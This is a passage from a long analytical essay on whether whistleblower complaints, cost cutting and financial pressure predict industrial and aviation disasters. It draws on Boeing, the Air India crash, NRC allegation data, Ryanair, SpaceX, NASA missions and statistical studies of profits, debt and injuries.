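Researchers set the timing of a survey, but employees decide whether and when to complain, and a well-known accident can influence that decision. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening, called a door plug, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) cites figures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. aviation regulator, showing that the agency received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing between that day and the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That is a rise from about one a month to about 26.

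Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* says that submissions to Speak Up, the company's internal reporting channel, rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, after Boeing had redoubled its efforts to get employees to raise concerns. Its factories cannot have become that much worse so quickly. Boeing calls the increase a sign of progress, but a critic could just as easily cite it as a sign of decline, and we can't tell from the count alone which of them is right.

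The new complaints may still have been well founded. Some employees may have known about a problem for years and come forward only when they thought somebody would listen. In that case, the 11 reports from 2023 are the misleading figure, because an outsider who relied on them would have thought Boeing had fairly few problems just before the blowout. A low count can mean that little is wrong, or that employees are afraid to report problems or see no point in it.

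Only complaints that employees made before an accident should count as evidence that it was predictable. A March 2024 report about bad work in 2022 may help investigators find a cause, but it could not have warned anyone in 2022. Comparisons with other manufacturers also have to use complaints from before the blowout, since a rival whose aircraft were not in the news would have had no similar surge in complaints.

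The outcome of a complaint doesn't reliably show whether it was justified. Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers* cites a *Seattle Times* analysis which found that the FAA found no violation in more than 90% of the safety complaints made to it from 2020 through 2023. Some of those complaints were no doubt mistaken, but an overwhelmed agency will also miss real violations, so the 90% doesn't measure how often whistleblowers are wrong.

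### The Air India crash

After an accident, people also look again at old complaints. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Journalists soon recalled whistleblower claims about the 787. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, had alleged in 2024 that the company was joining sections of the fuselage badly and leaving gaps that could weaken the aircraft over time. Boeing rejected the claim.

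India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month after the crash that described a different kind of failure. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) recounts that both engines were running normally until about three seconds after liftoff, when their fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. They moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover in time. The bureau did not determine in the report whether a person, a mechanical fault or an electronic fault had moved the switches.

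Gaps in a fuselage do not readily explain why two fuel switches would move a second apart. Salehpour's allegation could be true and still have nothing to do with this crash. The link seemed plausible in June because the manufacturer and model matched and the public knew little else.

An older warning, a 2018 FAA bulletin about fuel switches on Boeing aircraft, fitted the accident much better. The FAA issued it after reports that some 737s had switches with the locking feature disengaged, which meant vibration or accidental contact could move them more easily. It recommended inspections but did not require them. So far, the physical evidence does not support reading the bulletin as an ignored warning of the accident. ETV Bharat's *Air-India Flight Crash* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a minister told India's parliament that a detailed examination had found no abnormality in the aircraft's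 fuel switches or their locks. Inspection of the complete thrust control module was still under way.

All of these warnings would be irrelevant if one of the pilots moved the fuel switches on purpose. In February 2026, the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* claimed that investigators were preparing to say that one almost certainly had. This remains unconfirmed. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* notes that the claim came from unnamed sources and that the Indian authorities did not respond to its questions. Pilots' associations and the captain's family accuse those behind such claims of trying to pin the blame on him.

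In November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was nearing completion. Later that month, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators to examine a January 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) quotes the federation as saying it was "not suggesting" that the fire had necessarily caused or contributed to the crash. There was still no date for the final report, and the cause of the crash remains undetermined.

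The evidence of the fire predates the Ahmedabad crash. NDTV's Hindi report *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था*, based on the aircraft's logs and photographs, describes how the crew received an electrical warning while descending towards Frankfurt and landed safely. An engineer cleared the fault messages and signed the aircraft back into service, then inspected the power panel and found a badly burnt switch.

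The log entries are genuine, like the e-mails from Macondo, but people looked for them because of the accident. The aircraft flew for more than three years after the fire, and only the maintenance records of other 787s would show how unusual such a fire was. To show that the fire contributed to the crash, investigators would also need to explain how damage to a panel that engineers reportedly replaced in 2022 could have caused two fuel switches to move in 2025.

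## How common the signs are at organisations without a disaster

The maintenance records of other 787s would show whether a burnt switch like the one on the Air India aircraft was unusual. Regulators, hotline companies and researchers have often already counted complaints, delays and job cuts at organisations of all kinds. Hardly any of those organisations had a disaster in the years covered, so the figures can serve as rough base rates.

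### Complaints to regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, publishes the number of allegations about each site. An allegation is an unconfirmed claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy. The January 2026 edition of its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* has 56 entries, nearly all of them operating plants. In 2025, people outside the agency made at least one allegation about 46 of the 56 (82%). Every entry had at least one between 2022 and 2025. Plants with no allegations in that time may be missing from the list, so the true shares could be slightly lower.

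No American reactor has had an accident as serious as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so as predictions of a disaster, the complaints from these four years have all been false positives so far. Because 82% of sites had a complaint, having one can raise a site's estimated risk by at most 22%, even if every future accident happens at a site with a complaint.

The number of complaints is more useful than whether there were any. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, the median operating site had three allegations that year from employees, contractors and anonymous sources. NRC staff look more closely at a site only when its count is far above the median, which for a plant with two reactors means more than three times the median. Two plants passed that threshold in 2024. Saint Lucie in Florida had 20 allegations, up from four the year before,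 and Quad Cities in Illinois had 11, up from three.

At Saint Lucie, a team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged that staff felt able to raise concerns. The threshold had led the NRC to one real problem and one apparent false alarm, which is a good result for a test that takes so little effort. But the NRC did not examine the plants below the threshold as closely, so the test may have missed others where staff were afraid to speak.

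The number of complaints also depends on how many people are working at a site and what they are doing. Onsite sources made 24, 38 and 28 allegations about the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2020, 2021 and 2022, when the reactors were under construction. They made five in 2023 and four in 2024, when the reactors entered service. Comparing Vogtle's 2021 count with that of an ordinary plant would have been misleading, because Vogtle's came from a huge building site.

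The NRC's reactor ratings allow a small test of whether complaints go with poorer performance. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the top category for 2025, five in the second and none in the three below. The five were at Hope Creek, South Texas, Summer and Watts Bar. All four sites had at least one complaint in 2025, but so did 42 of the other 52 entries on the January list, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

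A higher threshold of five complaints seems to separate the two groups of sites better. Two of the four sites reached it, compared with nine of the other 52, a ratio of about 2.9. This result is fragile because there are so few sites. If only one of the four had reached five complaints, the ratio would have been 1.4. The list also combines Hope Creek with the neighbouring Salem plant, so some of the complaints may concern Salem. The problems behind the lower ratings were of low safety significance, much less serious than an accident.

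The US Labor Department's whistleblower cases cover many more industries. Employees who believe their employer punished them for raising a concern can complain to the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which took on 3,243 cases in the year to September 2023. Of these, 2,309 came under the general workplace safety law, but only 64 came under the aviation law, 13 under the nuclear law and seven under the pipeline law. The total rose to 3,352 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a note by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers.

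These totals do not show what share of firms had a complaint, because OSHA does not break them down by employer. Sixty-four aviation cases could involve 64 companies or a handful. The totals also count alleged punishments, and a company may have dangerous equipment without punishing anyone who mentions it. About 24% of the cases that OSHA resolved in the 2023 fiscal year ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements. OSHA upheld the complaint in only 23 of 3,649 cases. A settlement may mean that the employer was at fault, or only that it wanted to avoid the cost of contesting the case.

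The number of aviation whistleblower cases would not have warned anyone of the 737 MAX crashes. OSHA's *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* records 106 in the 2017 fiscal year and 88, or 17% fewer, in the 2018 fiscal year, which ended a month before the Lion Air crash. However, the figures cover every American aviation employer, so falls elsewhere could have hidden a rise at Boeing.

### Complaints inside companies

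Most employees who complain do so to their own employer. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that employees and others made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. NAVEX sells the software that many companies use to handle such reports. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a rate that would give a company of 10,000 people 165 reports a year. Health and safety accounted for 6.6% of all reports, which would be about 11 of the 165.

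An accident investigator opening that company's files would therefore expect to find several safety complaints from the previous year, whether or not anything was wrong. Many would be justified. The median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, meaning it found at least some truth in them. Organisations substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, but only 16% of reports of retaliation.

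NAVEX leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so its sample cannot show how many have none. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies in Australia, asked 134 companies how many whistleblower disclosures they had received in the year to June 2025 (ASIC, 2025). It found that 78% had received at least one and 30 companies had received none. The total was 8,095, but 13 companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of it. The subject that most often ranked first at a company was mistreatment or a dispute at work, which has little to do with the risk of an explosion.

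Having no disclosures may mean that a company makes complaining difficult. Companies in the Australian sample with a dedicated web page for disclosures had a median of 0.32 per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 at those without one. NAVEX found that the number of recorded complaints also depends on which sources an organisation tracks. Organisations that tracked complaints from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 at those that tracked only their hotline and web form.

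Where employees take a complaint also matters. Many internal reports may be a sign that staff trust their managers to act. At Saint Lucie, operators went to the regulator when they no longer trusted the people above them. The same number of complaints could therefore be reassuring if made internally and alarming if made to a regulator, and a critic who adds the two together loses that information.

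Boeing drew few whistleblower reports for its size before the door-plug blowout, compared with nuclear plants. The FAA received 11 about the company in 2023, when it had about 170,000 employees. A nuclear plant with 800 workers and the median three allegations has nearly 60 times as many per worker. The comparison is rough because nuclear plants have government inspectors based on site, the two agencies count different things, and many Boeing staff work nowhere near an aircraft. But anyone who took 11 complaints as a warning would still have had to explain why an ordinary nuclear plant draws so many more per worker.

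Proven complaints are common too. The NRC substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a plant with three allegations a year would have a confirmed one about every 18 months. Australian companies upheld an average of 24% of the disclosures they investigated under the whistleblower law. Many organisations that never have an accident have therefore had an employee complaint that turned out to be true. Knowing what the complaint was about, and whether it concerned the part that later failed, would rule out many more of these organisations.

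### Late projects and job cuts

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, including dams, railways and computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

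If running late or over budget counts as a sign of pressure, almost every large project shows it, including most that end well.

The size of an overrun is more informative. Flyvbjerg's average cost overrun was 34% for oil and gas projects and 60% for aerospace projects. BP originally budgeted about $96 million for the Macondo well and overspent by more than $58 million, or about 60%. That is well above the oil and gas average but within the range of projects that finish without a blowout. Flyvbjerg's figures also cover whole projects rather than single wells, so the fairest comparison would be with other deepwater wells, where storms, stuck pipe and unexpected pressures regularly add days to the schedule.

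Job cuts are easier to count than cost cutting in general. The American Management Association surveyed its members, mostly medium-sized and large companies, every year for much of the 1990s. In most of those years, about half said they had eliminated jobs in the previous 12 months. The surveys are old and covered a single association, but layoffs are still routine. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical recent year, although many of those come from small firms and seasonal work.

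The table applies the 1/*p* limit from the earlier worked example to these counts.

| Sign | Share of ordinary organisations or projects with it | Most it could multiply the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation to the NRC about a reactor site, 2025 | 82% | 1.2 |
| A whistleblower disclosure at a company surveyed by ASIC, 2024–25 | 78% | 1.3 |
| A large project late or over budget, from Flyvbjerg's data | 91.5% | 1.1 |
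| Job cuts in the past year, from the 1990s surveys | about 50% | 2 |

These multipliers are upper limits, and the real ones would be lower if any disasters happen at organisations without the sign. They apply only to the signs as loosely defined here. A 25% cut in a refinery's fixed spending is much deeper than a typical round of layoffs and presumably much rarer, so it could be a stronger sign.

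### The pressure survey at Boeing

Employees can report pressure that never appears in a budget or a schedule. In 2016 Boeing surveyed its Authorised Representatives, employees who check the company's aircraft on behalf of the FAA. 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily's (2020) report on the congressional investigation into the 737 MAX. They answered two years before the first crash, but the investigators who selected the figure knew about both crashes.

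The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit research group, asks employees in general a similar question. Its 2023 Global Business Ethics Survey found that 17% of 2,845 employees at American for-profit companies felt pressure to compromise ethical standards. The 39% among Boeing's representatives is 2.3 times that rate, which suggests that they were more likely to feel pressured than the average employee.

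Comparing Boeing's 39% with the average of 17% across all employees does not give a likelihood ratio, because both figures are shares of employees, not shares of firms. For a likelihood ratio, a researcher would need to know how many firms have a group of staff in which at least 39% feel pressured. Boeing's result was a rare warning if one manufacturer in 20 has such a group, but fairly ordinary if one in three does, and the 17% average is compatible with either.

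Even among employees, the ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. The Institute of Business Ethics found a slightly lower American figure in 2024, while ECI's *Global Business Ethics Survey 2023* (2023) gives a higher median across 42 countries. The Volkov Law Group's *ECI’s Global Business Ethics Survey* breaks down the 2020 results by rank, and the differences between ranks are larger than those between countries or surveys.

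| Comparison group | Share reporting pressure | Boeing's 39% divided by this share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who are not managers, 2020 | 12% | 3.3 |
| US employees, 2024 (Institute of Business Ethics) | 14% | 2.8 |
| US for-profit employees, 2023 (ECI) | 17% | 2.3 |
| Median of 42 countries, 2023 (ECI) | 28% | 1.4 |
| Top managers, 2020 | 51% | 0.8 |
| Middle managers, 2020 | 63% | 0.6 |

Neither the first row, which a critic of Boeing could choose, nor the last, which a defender could choose, is a good comparison. The representatives had the authority to withhold an approval that their colleagues needed, so some pressure probably comes with the job at any manufacturer. They also answered a different question, and an engineer whose manager keeps asking when the paperwork will be ready might well report "undue pressure" without feeling that anyone had asked him to compromise his ethics.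 The surveys also date from different years, which matters because ECI found that pressure on American employees had fallen since 2020.

The best comparison would be with people doing the same job at other aircraft makers, answering the same question in 2016. Without that comparison, the 39% is still a reason for concern about Boeing's certification work, but it is a poor measure of how much Boeing differed from its competitors.

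The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes other signs that were probably much rarer. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the older 737 interchangeably. That gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid changes that would require more training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to the flight-control software that was later involved in both crashes, and found the result "catastrophic".

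The simulator result is closer to the Thiokol engineers' warning than to a general complaint about pressure, because it concerned one system and one way that system could fail. An outsider could not have used it, though. According to the committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA about it.

### Ryanair's cheap flights

The Irish airline Ryanair built its business on low costs, and its pilots have complained for years about fuel and fatigue. On 26 July 2012, storms over Madrid forced three of its aircraft to divert to Valencia, where all three declared emergencies because they were low on fuel. Spain's accident investigators found that the company's fuel policy met the legal minimum but tended to minimise the fuel its aircraft carried. The following year, a pilots' group published a survey of more than 1,000 of the airline's pilots, in which 89% said it lacked an open and transparent safety culture.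 Ryanair dismissed the survey, and the Irish Aviation Authority defended the airline's safety record.

Between its first flights in 1985 and its fortieth anniversary in 2025, Ryanair had no fatal crash. It had carried about two billion passengers by then, in aircraft with fewer than 200 seats, so it must have made at least ten million flights. That is enough flights to test whether the airline was simply lucky. If its risk had been one fatal crash in every two million flights, it should have had about five crashes, and the chance of having none would have been less than 1%.

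The record is weaker evidence that the airline was very safe rather than fairly safe. An airline with a risk of one fatal crash in ten million flights would have about a 37% chance of a clean record, and one with twice that risk would still have about a 14% chance. Forty years without a fatal crash therefore rules out a really dangerous airline, but not one whose risk was twice as high as it needed to be.

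Outside safeguards probably account for much of the rest. European rules set the minimum fuel for every flight and limit pilots to 900 hours of flying in a calendar year, so Ryanair cannot legally save money by carrying less fuel or having pilots fly longer hours than the rules allow. Many of its savings have no obvious connection with safety. It charges for meals, flies to cheaper airports and operates mostly one type of aircraft, which may make training and maintenance simpler. The term "cost cutting" covers these savings as well as cuts to a refinery's maintenance budget, which is one reason it predicts so little.

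Safeguards can weaken without causing a crash. In October 2025 a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Prestwick reached Manchester with about 220 kilograms of fuel, enough for a few minutes in the air, after failed attempts to land in a storm. British investigators treated it as a serious incident. Pilots had warned about this kind of near miss, and it is much more relevant to their complaints than the airline's 40 years without a fatal crash. To judge whether Ryanair's fuel policy made such events more likely, investigators would need to know how many similar low-fuel landings other airlines have per million flights.

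### SpaceX's injured workers and reliable rocket

SpaceX has a reputation for aggressive deadlines, and workers there have complained that managers put speed before their safety. Whether the company counts as a false positive depends on the kind of accident, because the complaints were accompanied by many everyday injuries. A 2023 Reuters investigation documented at least 600 injuries since 2014 that had not been public, including crushed limbs and head injuries. At the company's site near Brownsville, Texas, the 2022 rate was 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, six times the space industry average. Building prototype rockets there was closer to heavy construction than to ordinary factory work, which may explain part of the gap.

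The company's main rocket, Falcon 9, has a very different record. It first flew in 2010 and had made more than 400 flights by the end of 2024. SpaceX lost two of those missions to failures in flight, in 2015 and 2024, and another rocket exploded on its launch pad in 2016 during fuelling for a test. None of these accidents killed anyone. BP had the opposite combination at Texas City, with a low rate of everyday injuries and a deadly explosion.

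SpaceX's practices explain Falcon 9's safety record better than luck does. If each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, the company should have lost about 20 rockets in 400 flights. SpaceX flies the rocket often, mostly without people on board, and recovers most of its boosters for inspection, so engineers can find a weak part on a satellite launch before it threatens a crew. The capsule that carries astronauts also has an escape system, which the space shuttle lacked.

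SpaceX's record with people on board is much shorter. By the middle of 2025, it had launched crews 18 times, and every crew that had returned had landed safely. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, and at that rate 18 flights in a row would all be safe about three times in four. Falcon 9's hundreds of uncrewed flights are reassuring evidence about the rocket, but weaker evidence about the capsule, the escape system and the return to Earth.

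SpaceX's newer rocket, Starship, makes it harder to credit or blame the pressure itself. Two Starships broke up in flight in January and March 2025, under the same founder and much the same pressure to move fast. SpaceX tests Starship by flying prototypes that it expects to lose sometimes, so the losses are not evidence of carelessness. Starship's record differs from the older rocket's mainly because its design is less mature. Someone who knew only that SpaceX was in a hurry could not have predicted which rocket would fail.

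### NASA's cheap missions

People remember Ryanair and SpaceX as counterexamples partly because they succeeded. Hardly anyone cites ValuJet, an American low-cost airline that grew very quickly, as proof that low costs are harmless, because its 1996 crash killed all 110 people on board. A fair test needs a group defined without looking at the results. The missions in NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" programme of the 1990s are close to such a group.

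Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's head in 1992, wanted to replace a few expensive missions with many small ones, each with less money and time. The best-known success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover on Mars in July 1997 for about $265 million. Admirers treated it as a lesson in good management, and its tight budget looked like discipline. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team had supplied thruster data in imperial units to software that required metric ones. In December it lost the Mars Polar Lander and two small probes travelling with it. After these losses, tight budgets looked like negligence.

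Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer, reviewed the programme in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (2010) and counted 16 missions, of which ten succeeded. The six failures include one spacecraft that NASA cancelled before launch. All 16 missions involved cost cutting, so the sign preceded the ten successes as well as the six failures.

A failure rate of 38% is too high to dismiss the sign as meaningless, but the group includes no expensive missions for comparison. Those sometimes failed too. In 1993 NASA lost Mars Observer, which had cost more than $800 million, just before it was due to enter orbit. The acceptable failure rate also depends on price, and Ward notes that all 16 cheap missions together cost less than Cassini, NASA's large mission to Saturn. An agency that can buy several cheap spacecraft for the price of one expensive one may reasonably accept losing some of them, since no astronauts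 are on board, but a refinery could not justify the same trade-off because its failures can kill people.

David Bearden, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, looked for what separated failed small spacecraft missions from successful ones. He scored each spacecraft for complexity, based on features such as power, instruments and propulsion, then compared the scores with each project's budget and schedule. The failures tended to have too little money or time for their complexity. An independent team that reviewed the two lost Mars missions reached a similar view, estimating that the project was underfunded by about 30%.

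Both analyses came after the losses, so the analysts knew which missions their line had to separate from the successes. Bearden's approach is still much better than asking whether managers had cut costs, because he included successful missions and compared each budget with the work it had to pay for. Planners could also use it before a launch. Pathfinder and the Polar Lander were both cheap, but a planner in 1998 could have asked whether the lander's team had enough money for the tests its design required.

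## Statistical studies that compare many firms

Bearden could judge cheap spacecraft fairly because he included the ones that succeeded. Economists and accounting researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of companies in a similar way, using official records of accidents and injuries to estimate how much a warning sign raises the risk. Most of this research is about financial pressure, because listed companies publish accounts every year whether or not anything goes wrong.

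### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Because accidents can reduce profits, she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska, and the general improvement in safety over the period.

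Rose found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would have about one fewer accident every 20 years. Rose counted an event as an accident if it caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft.

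The estimate is imprecise. Her standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 14% fewer accidents to slightly more. Fatal accidents were even rarer, at about one per airline every six years, and she estimated their link with profits less precisely.

Bad management might also cause both thin profits and accidents. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own average over the years. The link between profits and accidents became stronger and more precise, which is hard to explain if some airlines were well run and others badly run throughout. The comparison does not rule out the possibility that an airline's management got worse, hurting profits first and safety later.

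Profits seemed to matter most at the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with 14% to 19% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident figures were too noisy to establish that size made a difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, which airlines reported about 29 times as often. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at large ones higher profits went with more. But a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one, so these figures have the same weakness as counts of complaints.

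Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that the airline's results were above or below the target. Madsen did not think managers near a target consciously decided to cut safety spending to reach it.

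Rose's results suggest that an airline that has just lost a lot of money is more dangerous, while Madsen's suggest it is safer. They may both be right, because Rose measured profit margin and Madsen measured how far profit was from a goal. An airline that expects thin profits every year can have a low margin and be exactly on target. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after the industry's deregulation in 1978 and again found that lower profits went with more accidents. This adds support for Rose's result, but an outsider who knows only that an airline is losing money still has little reason to change their estimate of its risk by much.

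### Debt, forecasts and injuries

Workplace injuries are much more common than air accidents, so researchers can detect smaller effects. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) examined injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 American companies. They expected companies short of money to spend less on maintenance, training and supervision, because the benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate.

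When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The increase was 6.5% for injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. An average workplace in the sample had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so the extra debt was associated with less than one additional injury a year. Injury rates at a single workplace varied over time by about 2 per 100 employees, nearly nine times the increase linked to the debt, so nobody could spot the effect by watching one workplace.

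A company's debt and its injury rate can share a cause. Heavy machinery, for example, injures people and also makes good collateral for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years. Injuries rose after debt did but were unrelated to debt the company took on later, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. A link between cash flow and injuries disappeared in this comparison, and the researchers did not regard the debt result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

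For better evidence they turned to three events that gave some companies more cash than others, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax break let American companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- From August 2007 lenders became reluctant to renew loans, which hurt companies whose debts were about to fall due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

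Companies that gained cash generally had fewer injuries afterwards than similar companies that did not, and those that lost cash had more. An increase in cash flow of one standard deviation went with a fall of 8.4% to 11.9% in the injury rate. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, and hidden differences between companies could have affected any one of the three tests. But to explain all three results, the same difference would have to distort three unrelated tests in the same direction, so the evidence that a shortage of money raises injuries is fairly strong.

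An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it did not compare each firm or workplace with itself over time. It also measured safety by the violations inspectors found, and a company can let its workplace become more dangerous without breaking a rule. Research on lenders supports the newer result. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, such as a limit on its debt, the lender gains power over how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports worse workplace safety after such breaches and attributes it to the lender's pressure to cut costs.

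Investors can also put pressure on a company that isn't short of cash. Share prices often fall sharply when profits miss stock analysts' forecasts, even by a cent a share. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies that met or barely beat the forecast, on the theory that many of them had strained to do so. These companies had an injury rate about 12% higher than others.

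UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, and that "barely" meant by no more than two cents a share. At the median workplace of a company that just met or beat its forecast, about 1 worker in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with 1 in 27 elsewhere. The difference in injury rates ranged from 5% to 15%, depending on which other factors Caskey and Ozel took into account.

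The companies' financial accounts suggest how pressure to meet forecasts affected workers. Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where spending on areas such as training and oversight had fallen, and where each employee produced more. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts. Managers have stronger reasons to notice injuries in all three settings.

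The weakness is that nobody directly observed the pressure to meet forecasts. A company can narrowly meet its forecast by chance, and one that tried just as hard but missed by a cent counts as a comparison firm. The sign also comes too late to warn of that quarter's injuries, because outsiders see it only when the company publishes its results.

Later researchers have found similar effects for other kinds of pressure from investors. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who bet on a falling share price. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, perhaps because analysts also watch how managers behave. A company can therefore have many analysts, which is associated with lower risk, and only just meet their forecasts, which is associated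 with higher risk.

### Busy mines and reactors under new owners

Cost cutting and schedule pressure often appear together in accident reports, but a company cuts costs when money is short, and it may rush because business is good and every hour of production is valuable. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two in American metal mines by using changes in world metal prices, which no single mine controlled.

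When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, even though the mine was earning more. Stopping work for safety costs more when the output is worth more. By contrast, injuries fell when a change in prices gave a mine more cash without making its own output more valuable. Both a shortage of cash and a high output price can therefore make a mine less safe, and strong demand can be a worse sign than low profit. A critic who looks only for budget cuts would overlook the risk at the busiest mines.

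Nuclear power provides a test of whether the profit motive makes owners less careful about safety. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept what they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, so that improvements across the whole industry are not counted as effects of the sales.

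Hausman found that safety improved after the reactors were sold. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation all fell relative to the unsold reactors. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. She suggests that owners selling electricity at market prices had good reason to prevent trouble, since a reactor earns a great deal while running and nothing while shut down.

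The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and without the years 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. She published a reply the same year. Neither analysis found a decline in safety, though with such rare events a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

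That result does not show that the profit motive is harmless elsewhere. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expects to close a reactor soon might skip repairs. The study also compares types of ownership, not sizes of budget cuts. The result still counts against the general charge that a company was dangerous because it wanted to make money, since the same motive can lead to better maintenance where an accident or shutdown is expensive for the owner.

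### Complaints that go with fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used these systems more later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines, which suggests that frequent complaints are not a straightforward sign of danger.

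The data came from NAVEX. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains that the researchers judged a system by the number of complaints, how much information employees provided, and how often managers followed up. In the 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

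Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a company whose employees report problems internally to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. The parents hear about more trouble than parents whose child keeps quiet, but they can act sooner.

The study does not prove that encouraging complaints prevents lawsuits. Well-run companies may both treat employees fairly and promote their hotlines, in which case the complaints would have no effect. A company that hears about a grievance early may also settle it privately, which avoids a lawsuit without fixing the underlying problem. And many of the reports concerned theft, harassment or financial manipulation, which have little to do with the risk of a refinery explosion. Still, companies with more internal complaints faced fewer lawsuits on average, which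 is the opposite of what a critic assumes when treating every complaint as evidence against a company.

Fear of retaliation also affects how many complaints reach the authorities. A 2021 study cited by UCLA Anderson Review found that employees made more whistleblowing complaints about safety where unemployment benefits were higher. Higher benefits do not make a factory more dangerous, but they reduce how much employees lose if they are fired for speaking up.

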